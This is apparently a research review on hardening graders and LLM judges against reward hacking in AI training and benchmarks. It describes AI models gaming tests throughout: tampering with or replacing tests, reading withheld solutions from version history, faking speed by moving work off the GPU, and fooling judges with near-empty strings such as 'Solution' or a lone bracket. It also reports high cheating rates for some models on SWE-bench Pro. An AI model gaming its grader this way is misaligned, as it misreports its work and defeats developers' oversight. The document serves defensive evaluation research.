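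Other fixes work but are later undone. Stone (2022) traces a Safari flaw that Apple fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. It became public in 2022, when attackers were already using it. Regression tests exist to catch this kind of failure, but it isn't the most common kind. Google's table for 2022 marks only two of the 17 variants as regressed patches. Most of the rest probably needed a new trigger, so replaying the original attack would have missed them. A suite that stores several variants of each exploit has a better chance of catching them, though nobody can list every variant in advance.

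Sometimes a fix is sound but hasn't reached every copy. When Beer (2022) wrote about a flaw in a graphics driver that many Android phones use, the driver's maker had already fixed it, but phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and others were still vulnerable. Cursor's audit found the same problem in SWE-bench environments that predated the maintainers' repair. Because benchmarks are often copied and repackaged, a developer should run the suite on the copy that will produce the rewards, even if the original has passed.

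### Would isolation make the suite redundant?

Many of the exploits in this section work only because the policy's files or programs share an environment with the grader. A developer could reasonably object that properly separating the two would be better than continuing to retest these exploits. The evidence for separation is strong. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moving the grader into its own container reduced the success rate of hinted attacks on Terminal Bench to below 20% for all three attacking models, before any other repair.

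Isolating the grader from the policy should come first, and it will turn many entries into tests that pass every time. But someone still has to decide which files to copy from the policy's container to the grader's. The same paper describes a task based on a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. Grading ran in a fresh container, but the whole project directory was copied into it, including the tests, so a policy could still replace the real tests with its own. Test tampering, one of the oldest known exploits, had survived a change that should have ended it. The loop had to restrict the transfer to the one file that the policy was supposed to change. Any later version that widens the transfer again, perhaps because an honest solution needed another file, would bring the exploit back.

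Maintainers keep having reason to relax isolation because it can break legitimate programs. That is why Zhong and colleagues relaxed one of their two KernelBench defences, which ran each timed trial in a separate thread. At round 5, relaxing both defences let most of Gemini's unhinted attacks succeed again, but by round 8 the grader could do without the separate threads. A maintainer who makes such a change can't know which case applies without rerunning the attacks.

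Isolation can also leave a leak in the environment itself. Cursor describes a task built from a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool. The environment's image dated from after the bug was fixed, and its installed copy of jq already contained the fix. When the model tried to reproduce the bug with that copy, it got a clue from outside the project's history that someone had solved the problem. Rebuilding an image with newer software could introduce the same kind of leak into a previously clean environment.

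Some exploits work without crossing the boundary improperly. In one terminal task from Zhong and colleagues' audit, the policy had to add a line to a configuration file so that a service would wait for its data disk. It added the line as a comment, which has no effect, and passed because the grader only searched for the text. A grader in a separate container would have received the same file and given the same reward. In another task, the policy had to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but secure and ordinary deletion leave the same visible result inside the container. No grader could tell them apart there, so the developer would have to redesign the evaluation environment.

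Keeping the entries that isolation has made redundant costs little, because rescoring a stored KernelBench attack requires no model calls, only the time to run the submitted program. By comparison, Zhong and colleagues spent roughly $5,000 on model calls across all their hardening runs and evaluations.

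## Does passing the known exploits predict resistance to new ones?

Passing the known exploits predicts resistance to new ones to some extent, but a grader that blocks every known exploit can still be easy to cheat. In one experiment, an automated system hardened the graders of 53 KernelBench tasks. Claude Opus 5 then attacked them using descriptions of seven known exploits, and every attempt failed. When the same model could read the graders' code instead, 81.1% of its attempts succeeded.

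*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026) tested whether models available today can harden graders against stronger models that arrive later. Two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, repaired the graders. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the repaired graders without receiving any record of the repairs.

### How the October experiment worked

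The system first moves the grader into its own container. To determine which of the policy's files may be copied there, it runs the task's reference solution in a throwaway copy of the environment, notes which files change, and uses them to build a list of paths to copy. The first list is broad and usually includes the whole working directory.

A loop of attack and repair then runs for at most 15 rounds. It is much like the one in the June study by Zhong and colleagues, but the attacker can read the grader's code in every round, and the fixer can also change the list of copied files.

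Each repair has to pass three checks before the loop accepts it:

1. A reviewing model looks for repairs that weaken the tests or change what the task demands.
2. Every stored honest solution must still pass.
3. A model that sees neither the grader's code nor the reference solution must solve the task from scratch.

If a repair fails a check, the fixer gets the reason and tries again.

Each of the three stronger models then had three attempts per task in each condition. Hinted attackers received all the known strategies at once. Unhinted attackers received only the instruction to cheat. Informed attackers received the grader's code and the list of copied files, but no strategies. An attack counted only if it earned the reward and a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, confirmed that it was an exploit. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt.

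| Graders | Hinted | Unhinted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102 tasks), original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Terminal Bench, after separation | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Terminal Bench, after the loop | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks), original | 67.9% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| KernelBench, after separation | 3.8% | 3.1% | 92.5% |
| KernelBench, after the loop | 0% | 0% | 81.1% |
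| SETA (155 tasks), original | 98.7% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| SETA, after separation | 39.1% | 62.8% | 95.1% |
| SETA, after the loop | 15.9% | 35.1% | 74.2% |

By most measures, the hardening worked. Opus could initially exploit 295 tasks across the three benchmarks without hints. After hardening, it failed to exploit 201 of them in three unhinted attempts each. Its honest pass rate on Terminal Bench fell from 93.1% to 91.2%. Honest pass rates fell more on SETA, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini.

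These rates don't show how common weak graders are. The 102 Terminal Bench tasks were ones that Luna could both solve and exploit, so the sample leaves out tasks that Luna couldn't exploit in the first place.

### What the gaps between the columns mean

On Terminal Bench, moving the grader out of reach stopped most of the known exploits on its own, but an attacker who could read the code did almost as well as before, dropping only from 99.3% to 96.1%. The eight known strategies all belong to one class, and this single change blocks most of that class. A developer who tested only those eight would have concluded that the work of securing the grader was nearly finished.

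On the original Terminal Bench graders, Opus did better with the hints than without them. After separation, all three models did worse with the hints. The researchers suggest that fixed guidance becomes less relevant as the environment changes. An attacker that follows a list of blocked routes has less effort left for finding open ones, so testing a hardened grader with hints can understate what the model would achieve without them.

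The gap between unhinted and informed attacks measures the weaknesses that remain but that an attacker doesn't find without reading the code. On KernelBench, unhinted attacks never worked, while informed ones succeeded at least once on 88.7% of the tasks. The graders had become hard to cheat without reading the code, but they were still unsound. Hinted attacks also never succeeded on KernelBench, but this is weaker evidence of resistance to new exploits than it seems, because the hints came from the team's own preliminary runs and the agents in the loop shared notes that the team had kept from earlier runs.

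One KernelBench task, which asks for a fast program to average a large array, shows how a weakness can survive repairs. The loop's attacker first tampered with the reference results, then read them, then altered the reference program. After repairs blocked these exploits, it returned correct results during the grader's correctness check and empty ones during timing. The fixer made the grader check every timed run. The attacker then calculated the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied new inputs for each run.

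After five repairs, the loop classed the task as robust because one model, weaker than Opus, had failed in three more attacks. Opus then beat the task's grader, which measured only GPU time, by doing the calculation on the CPU and giving the GPU only trivial work. This made the program appear extremely fast.

The other two attackers followed the same pattern with lower success rates. On the finished Terminal Bench graders, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 2.3% of hinted, 7.8% of unhinted and 49.3% of informed attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 1.0%, 8.2% and 40.2%.

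### One repair against a fixed set, or a new search after each repair

One part of the experiment comes close to how a developer would use a fixed suite. The researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated Terminal Bench grader, with a budget of 45 attempts, and had the fixer make a single repair against the whole collection. They did this once with the validation checks and once without. They also ran the loop with various parts removed. These are Opus's results per attempt, sorted by the hinted rate:

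| Version of the graders | Hinted | Unhinted | Informed | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without separation | 82.0% | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Separation only | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Loop, attacker cannot read the code | 15.7% | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Single repair, validated | 15.4% | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Loop, list of copied files fixed | 14.1% | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
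| Single repair, not validated | 8.8% | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Loop without patch review | 7.8% | 13.7% | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| Full loop | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Loop without the fresh solver | 5.2% | 9.8% | 73.2% | 91.5% |
| Loop without stored honest solutions | 4.9% | 9.5% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| Loop without any validation | 4.9% | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

With validation, informed attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time after the single repair and 63.1% of the time after the full loop. Without validation, the rate after the single repair was lower, at 72.5%, but the graders rejected many more legitimate solutions. The loop without validation, in the last row, shows the same tradeoff, with the lowest attack rates in the table and also the lowest legitimate pass rate. Attack rates are therefore comparable only between graders that accept about the same share of legitimate solutions.

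The Astropy task shows what a fixed collection of exploits misses. The loop stopped the policy from replacing the tests and added tests that belonged to the grader. The next attack disabled a NumPy function that those tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but a new attack found and overwrote it while the tests were running. The fixer then put the comparisons directly into the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, until the grader worked out correctness independently and required every test to run.

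The single repair also gave this task its own tests, but they still depended on the NumPy function. Opus's informed attacks beat that version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none. No collection made beforehand could have included the attack on the fixer's own comparison function, because the fixer hadn't written that function yet. Repairs add new code, which may have weaknesses that no recorded exploit targets.

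The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the two methods used different amounts of computing. Model calls cost about $153 for the full loop and about $25 for the single repairs. But the extra attacks can't fully explain the loop's better results. After two rounds, with three attack attempts allowed per round, the loop's informed rate had already fallen to 76.8% and its unhinted rate to 18.3%, both lower than the validated single repair's rates.

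A harder problem is that the loop also gave the fixer more chances to make repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from new attacks and how much from second and third tries at fixing. Having the fixer work until all the stored attacks failed would help separate the two, but the researchers didn't run that version.

The loop's later rounds also brought improvements that barely showed up in tests on the known exploits. Between round 5 and round 15, the informed rate fell from 72.9% to 63.1%, while the hinted rate fell by two percentage points and the unhinted rate by one. Most of this improvement depended on letting the loop's attacker read the code. When it couldn't, the final informed rate was 91.2%, only about five points lower than with separation alone.

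### What the known exploits did predict

The table also contains evidence in favour of suites. Excluding the first row, the other ten versions rank in the same order by hinted and unhinted attacks, apart from two ties. The order for informed attacks is similar but matches less closely. A developer who could test these graders only with the eight known strategies would have chosen fairly well among them.

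Some differences between neighbouring rows are small enough to be chance, and the ten versions are closely related. They all started from the same separated graders, and nobody had repaired any of them while able to see the hints. Under those conditions, resistance to the known exploits seems to have reflected the grader's general quality.

The first row breaks the pattern. The loop without separation produced graders that let through 82.0% of hinted attacks, while separation without any repairs let through 18.3%, a gap of 64 points on known exploits. On unhinted attacks the two are nearly equal, at 33.3% and 30.1%, and on informed attacks the unseparated graders are slightly better. So results on the known exploits ranked graders of the same basic design well, but greatly overstated the difference between two designs, one of which happened to block the class of attack that all eight exploits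 came from.

That row also shows that known exploits can be the harder test. When graders still shared an environment with the policy, repairs stopped most unhinted attacks but few hinted ones. The June study found the same pattern on Terminal Bench, where the grader and policy also shared an environment. Zhong and colleagues note that agents had not been using the eight human-discovered exploits in the wild.

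Whether a suite is too easy or too hard depends on where its entries came from and what the repair changed. If one structural change blocks the class of exploits that most entries belong to, the suite overstates the grader's resistance to new exploits. If the entries rely on techniques that the repairing model did not come up with, the suite may be harder on the grader than any current policy would be.

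### Closing a route and closing a channel

The attackers in these experiments were told to cheat. Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI instead studied ordinary evaluation runs. Their 2026 paper, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, covers 3,810 passing attempts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. Software first searched each attempt for warning signs, such as commands that read the version history. A language model then judged whether the pass was earned, and a second one argued the opposite case. If they disagreed, another model decided.

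An attempt counted as a violation only if there was evidence of a concrete way around the evaluation, an intention to use it, and an effect on the grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves to check the judges. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges' labels matched theirs on all 31.

The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the share of compared tasks where at least one passing attempt was a violation.

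| Model | Tasks compared | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A record of the older models' exploits would have been little help in predicting the rise in violations. On tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 25 where Opus 4.7 had none, and the reverse happened once. For GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.1 Codex, the corresponding counts were 70 and one.

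But Luo and colleagues found that their existing categories of cheating covered most of what the newer models did. The most common was unauthorised use of reference solutions, especially from the version history, which developers had known about since 2025. A suite that listed individual exploits on individual tasks would have missed most of the increase in cheating, but one that tested every task for a readable version history would have caught much of it.

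The fall in the latest models is harder to interpret. The researchers describe all these comparisons as descriptive because access to the history and the internet varied between runs and they didn't correct for it. They don't attribute the fall to better alignment, since a change of configuration could have removed the opportunity to cheat. The latest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, and the violation rate excludes failed tasks. That explains only a little of the fall, since Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the same 36 tasks where Fable 5.1 had 11%. Opus 4.7 had three attempts per task and Fable 5 had one, but the extra attempts would raise Opus 4.7's rate, so they can't explain why Fable 5's was higher.

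The team then repaired three tasks, tested them again, and introduced two terms for judging the repairs. *Route closure* means that replaying the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information. *Empirical channel closure* means that no new attempt reaches that information by any route, for a stated set of models and number of attempts.

One repaired SWE-bench Pro task blocked a known exploit but not a new one. The recorded attempt had read a protected version of the project from its history, and the same command failed when replayed after the repair. But the repair had left a readable copy of the withheld test elsewhere in the environment, and one of the team's seven new attempts read it. The team deleted the copy and ran the task again with two models. No attempt reached the protected content, and one passed legitimately.

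Seven attempts is not many. If each had a one-in-seven chance of finding such a copy, all seven would miss it about a third of the time. A result of "no attempt got through" means little without the number of attempts, so the definition of channel closure includes that number.

In another case, the task was to reconstruct a model of an industrial robot. Three AI models had all downloaded a published description of the robot, each from a different repository. Blocking the addresses in the recordings would have stopped all three replays, but a model could still have downloaded the description from elsewhere, so the team blocked all internet access. Afterwards, only one of nine new attempts passed, and the judges found it honest. The third repair removed a published fix from a task's version history. A configuration field in the same task also named the fix, but the software that ran the task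 ignored that field, so editing it would have looked like a repair without having any effect.

Three tasks on two benchmarks show that a replay can mislead, but they are too few to show how often. Rajan ran a larger test on repaired tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an overhaul of the benchmark in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing every problem that an automated audit had flagged. They hardened every grader and validated each repair by having someone solve the task again without seeing the original solution. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, once with the tests visible and once without, and confirmed an exploit on 23 of them.

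One of these exploits was supposed to be a general tool for rewriting database queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Rajan counted only wrong patches, so none of the 23 involves copying the right answer. Another 35 tasks accepted patches that Rajan's checks couldn't confirm as right or wrong.

Even the claim that a known exploit no longer works needs to be checked by running the exploit. In an earlier experiment, Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits on eight SWE-bench Verified tasks. A language-model judge classified seven of the tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran the new tests against the correct solutions and the exploits, and found that only one task had been repaired.

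### How much should informed attacks count?

The most alarming numbers come from attackers that could see the grader's code, which is arguably an unfair advantage. Zhong and colleagues point out that a policy in training or evaluation normally sees the task and its working environment but not that code.

Informed attackers can have a large advantage over blind ones. On one KernelBench task, informed attackers twice found the trick of slowing down the reference program. None of 49 blind attempts found it, although in principle an attacker could have worked it out from the speedup formula. Rajan's audit of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a later release, found only two exploitable tasks out of 62, and in both cases the attacker had read the tests.

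Policies also don't always use the exploits a grader permits. Rajan found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. The reviewing models judged only 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on its public leaderboard to be wrong. Both figures are lower bounds, and nobody had told the leaderboard models to cheat. An informed success rate of 63% or 81% therefore poorly predicts how much cheating will occur in training.

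The unhinted rate is a better guide to what a policy might find today, but it probably understates what one would find during training. The October experiment gave each model only three attempts per task, and a policy in training gets far more. Even within three attempts, Opus found an unhinted exploit on half of the hardened tasks in SETA, the kind of set developers use for training. A more capable blind attacker may also later find the weaknesses that only informed attackers can use now, and the SWE-bench Pro figures suggest that models can change a lot between releases.

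Known exploits may predict more when they come from the policy itself or a closely related model. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation find similar exploits, so an attacker from the policy's generation is unlikely to miss what the policy would find. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports a version of this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and used stricter tests to count how many wrong answers the original tests accepted. They then trained the model against the original tests. The problems where those tests had accepted wrong answers before training were largely the ones where wrong answers earned reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The untrained model had already been producing the same wrong answers, which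 fits with training selecting existing errors instead of creating new ones.

This is the best evidence that a quick check before training can predict what training will reward. It applies to an unrepaired grader, short problems and a policy whose own mistakes supplied the sample, and a suite rarely has all three advantages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes closing known routes by grading patches in a separate environment and removing later history from the task images, and also having a language model examine every passing submission for signs of an exploit.

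## What changes when the grader is a language model?

Replaying an exploit once against a test script usually shows whether it still works. A language-model judge may accept the same exploit on one problem and reject it on the next, so the result for each entry in the suite is the rate at which the judge accepts the exploit. The judge's weaknesses can also change whenever a developer retrains it, rewords its instructions or switches to a newer model. Developers usually repair a judge by training it on examples of the exploits it accepted, because there is no faulty line of code to delete. Those examples may be the same ones that the suite uses as tests.

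### Ten answers with nothing in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and had to reply yes or no. During training, the policy's responses shrank to a few words. By the end, 94% of its responses to new questions were a single stock phrase that introduces reasoning, with nothing after it. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses as correct.

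The researchers then wrote ten near-empty responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases that open a solution, including the word "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each one to a range of judges on five sets of questions. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
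|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained as a judge | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The right-hand column matters more for training, because a policy needs only one response that works. General-Verifier has a lower average than GPT-4o, but it accepted one opening phrase on 87% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed these weaknesses. On real answers, for example, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

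For the repair, Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 examples that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions again, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled it as wrong. Training Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples produced Master-RM-7B, which rejected nearly all of the ten responses and still agreed well with human graders (0.90). None of the ten had appeared in the training data, so they were still a fair test.

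The added fragments probably account for less of the improvement than it appears from the bottom row. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same base model but had no such fragments, already averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model. Most of the improvement seems to come from ordinary training as a judge, although the base model also had a different prompt.

### The repaired judge outside the list

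Later work tested Master-RM on other strings. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for short, natural-looking responses that make judges output "yes". They counted a problem as exploited if any string in a set worked, and the sets often held hundreds of strings. By this measure, they exploited more than 90% of problems in 22 of 24 combinations of general-purpose judge and question set. They then took strings found using those judges and tried them on specialised judges, including Master-RM and the older Omni-Judge.

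| Question set | Master-RM, ten listed strings | Master-RM, new strings | Omni-Judge, ten listed strings | Omni-Judge, new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.00% | 2.25% | 0.00% | 96.46% |
| MATH | 0.00% | 9.63% | 0.01% | 99.41% |
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 8.86% | 0.00% | 99.79% |
| Multi-subject | 0.02% | 2.33% | 0.34% | 49.47% |

A developer who tested only the ten listed strings would have rated Master-RM and Omni-Judge about equally sound. Master-RM also resisted most of the new strings, while Omni-Judge had almost no resistance to them. When the researchers added the strings to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, Master-RM accepted none and Omni-Judge accepted 58.1%.

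Li and colleagues also trained Omni-Judge on 265 of the strings, and its false-positive rate on those strings fell from 99.1% to zero. On strings found against other model families, the rate rose from 30.4% to 32.3%. Omni-Judge had overfit to the suite it was trained on, and retesting it with only the training strings would have hidden this.

Two of the nine classes of string made up 230 of the 265 examples. When the researchers gave all nine classes equal weight, the rate on unfamiliar strings fell to 10.0%. Equal weighting isn't always necessary, since training without it cut Qwen3-30B's rate on unfamiliar strings from 98.3% to 0.4%. But developers can't tell whether their judge needs it without keeping some strings, and preferably some whole classes, out of the training data.

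Hardening also helped in actual training. Five of ten runs on MATH problems collapsed into many false positives with the original Qwen3-30B as judge, and none did with the hardened version. Most of the false positives were empty responses, which the hardened judge rejected even though its training strings had not covered them. The policy in these runs was very small, and a larger one exploited the original judge less.

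### Every change makes a new judge

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges with one string from each of 14 exploit classes, on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone curly bracket on 84.7% of the problems but almost never accepted any other string. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer and smaller model, accepted each string on at most 1.5% of the problems. A suite built from one model's failures could therefore be nearly useless for testing the next.

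Retraining can also make a judge more accurate but easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier is a small DeepSeek model trained further as a judge. That training raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the share of problems on which the model accepted the bracket from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, policies exploited the retrained judge in all three training runs and the original model in one of three.

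Changing the prompt can have an even larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the model's average false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. They suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. On general questions, many of which can't be graded without seeing the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. But when they asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, its rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

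Prompts may also explain why the two studies of near-empty responses got different results. Zhao and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 14.3% for Omni-Judge on the ten strings, while Li and colleagues found almost no false positives. Zhao's team used the judge's own prompt template, while Li's team seems to have used a different one for its main tests. Suite results should therefore include the exact model, prompt and settings that produced them.

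Tuning a judge's prompt carries the same risk of overfitting as training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories.

A developer could instead add a rule that rejects a known string before the judge reads it. Lyu and colleagues did this in two training runs, blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run. The policy then exploited another pattern, 10 training steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

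### Getting many entries from one

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often a judge accepts an answer. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" as an answer on 40.1% of GSM8K problems, but "The solution" on 7.6%. Lyu and colleagues found strings whose acceptance rates differed from their class average by up to 67 percentage points, so one string can't represent a class.

Transformation tests produce variants with little effort. A developer changes a stored item in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdict. A reworded exploit must still fail, a correct answer in a new layout must still pass, and a correct answer with one decisive detail changed must fail. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, an idea that dates from 1998.

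Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used such tests on the grader for *Gaia2*, their benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone. The grader compares the policy's actions with a reference list. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the policy replied to, and uses a language-model judge for free text. In early training runs, the policy learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code. The messages contained no useful answer, but the code led the judge to accept them. The exploit stopped after the developers added a general check on the style of the text.

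Froger and colleagues test the grader by altering reference actions, some so that they stay correct and others so that they become wrong, and checking whether the grader's verdicts match the known answers. The test needs no new human labels, so they can rerun it after every change. But they warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that the altered actions may not resemble what a policy does.

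They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The grader matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model that received all the criteria in one prompt matched 72%, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct. Exact checks leave a judge fewer decisions to get wrong, but they don't eliminate its errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge accepted 15.1% of responses with no final answer, and adding a rule-based check reduced this only to 11.5%.

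A learned reward model needs a different kind of entry, because its score has no built-in pass mark. The entry can be a pair of answers, which the model passes if it scores the better one higher. RewardBench is a public collection of such pairs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) transforms RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors or renaming variables in code.

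Ten leading reward models were tested on RewardBench pairs rewritten with 28 different transformations, and all types of model lost accuracy. In the original mathematics pairs, the correct answer always had its result in a box and the wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original score had come from recognising the box. Among the seven models that score answers directly, the one that ranked first on the original pairs lost that position under 18 of the 28 transformations.

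The researchers then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. For a prompt *x*, an answer *y* with human score *s*, and a paraphrase *y′*, training minimised

(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)² + α(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*))²

where *r* is the model's score and α sets the penalty for treating the two versions differently. The table gives the accuracy lost under the transformations, in percentage points.

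| Training method | Ordinary chat | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Paraphrases added as extra examples | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Penalty for different scores | 7.9 | 8.7 |

The training used only paraphrases, but the model also became more resistant to the other transformations. On ordinary chat, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on the original pairs and rose from 78.3% to 82.6% on the transformed pairs. Testing on only the original pairs would have missed this improvement.

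Some transformations suit one judge and not another. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but can raise its score for coverage. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies a fixed set of changes to layout, wording, length and meaning. *SANE* instead uses a language model to devise tests for each judge's criterion. This produced 108 suitable transformations across five criteria, compared with seven from the harness. The tests exposed failures on all five criteria, including professionalism and toxicity, where the harness had found none.

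### How many trials does a pass need?

A judge that accepts an exploit with probability *p* rejects it in all *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the judge accepts the exploit 5% of the time, it has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of rejecting it in all ten trials.

| True acceptance rate | Chance of passing 10 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
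| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, if a grader never accepts a string in *n* trials, the string's true acceptance rate is probably below 3/*n*. For a string that failed on all 471 of Lyu and colleagues' problems, that bound would be about 0.6%.

The trials have to be independent, and repeated calls on one problem usually aren't. Developers often run judges at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness, so a second call mostly repeats the first verdict. Even with more randomness, acceptances may cluster on certain problems, as successful attacks did on Terminal Bench. Spreading the trials over many problems is better, using the settings the judge will have in training.

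Comparing two versions of a judge takes more trials, about 430 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Results on honest solutions should also be measured as a rate, because a rule that all must pass would block almost any judge. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of honest solutions would reject at least one out of 59 about 95% of the time. The false rejection rate can be much higher than 5%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers, though it accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

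The more often the policy tries an exploit, the lower the judge's acceptance rate for it must be. Before training, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the judge's acceptance rate for each pattern by the rate at which the policy produced it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six of them. The researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy beforehand because it almost never produced them naturally.

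Each training step used 256 responses, and no pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold in those runs. A policy that tried an exploit in 4% of its responses would reach that level if the judge accepted about 19% of the attempts, and 15 trials would probably reveal the exploit. If the policy tried it in 40% of its responses, an acceptance rate of 1.9% would be enough, and the developer would need about 160 trials to find it. These thresholds come from one small policy trained for 300 steps, and rarer exploits could take hold in a longer run.

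## Why do scores saturate, and can the unseen exploits be estimated?

An exploit suite is saturated when nearly every serious grader passes it, so its score no longer distinguishes them. This can happen even if nobody tunes a grader to the suite. A perfect score may mean that a grader has few weaknesses left, or only that the suite doesn't test the ones it still has.

### How a suite wears out

Software testers call part of the problem the "pesticide paradox", which Beizer (1990) described in *Software Testing Techniques* as the rule that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". Developers fix the bugs that a test exposes, so over time the remaining bugs are mostly ones the test can't expose.

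Beizer adds that test suites wear out even when nobody games the tests, because programmers who get feedback on their bugs stop making the same mistakes. The better the feedback, the sooner the suite stops finding bugs. Graders can improve in a similar way when tasks share code, as KernelBench's do. Someone who adds a task using a repaired grading script starts with a grader that already blocks many known exploits, perhaps without having seen the list of them.

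Suites also tend to contain the easy exploits, because people find those first. An exploit that appears in 1% of independent attacks will almost certainly turn up within 1,000 attacks. One that appears in 0.1% has a 37% chance of being missed, and one that appears in 0.01% has a 90% chance.

Each further exploit therefore takes more work to find. Böhme and Falk measured this for fuzzers in *Fuzzing*, using more than four CPU-years of runs on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the known bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug within 24 hours may require doubling the number of machines again. At that rate, ten more bugs would take about 1,000 times as many machines.

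The same law may not hold for language models, because they reason about their targets, but the October 2026 hardening experiment also had diminishing returns. On Terminal Bench, the first two rounds of attack and repair cut Claude Opus 5's informed success rate by 19 points, and the remaining 13 rounds cut it by only 14 more.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites several sources reporting that exploits are taking more steps, and more complex ones. We would expect this if developers had already blocked the simple exploits, but it could also just mean that newer models are better at long tasks.

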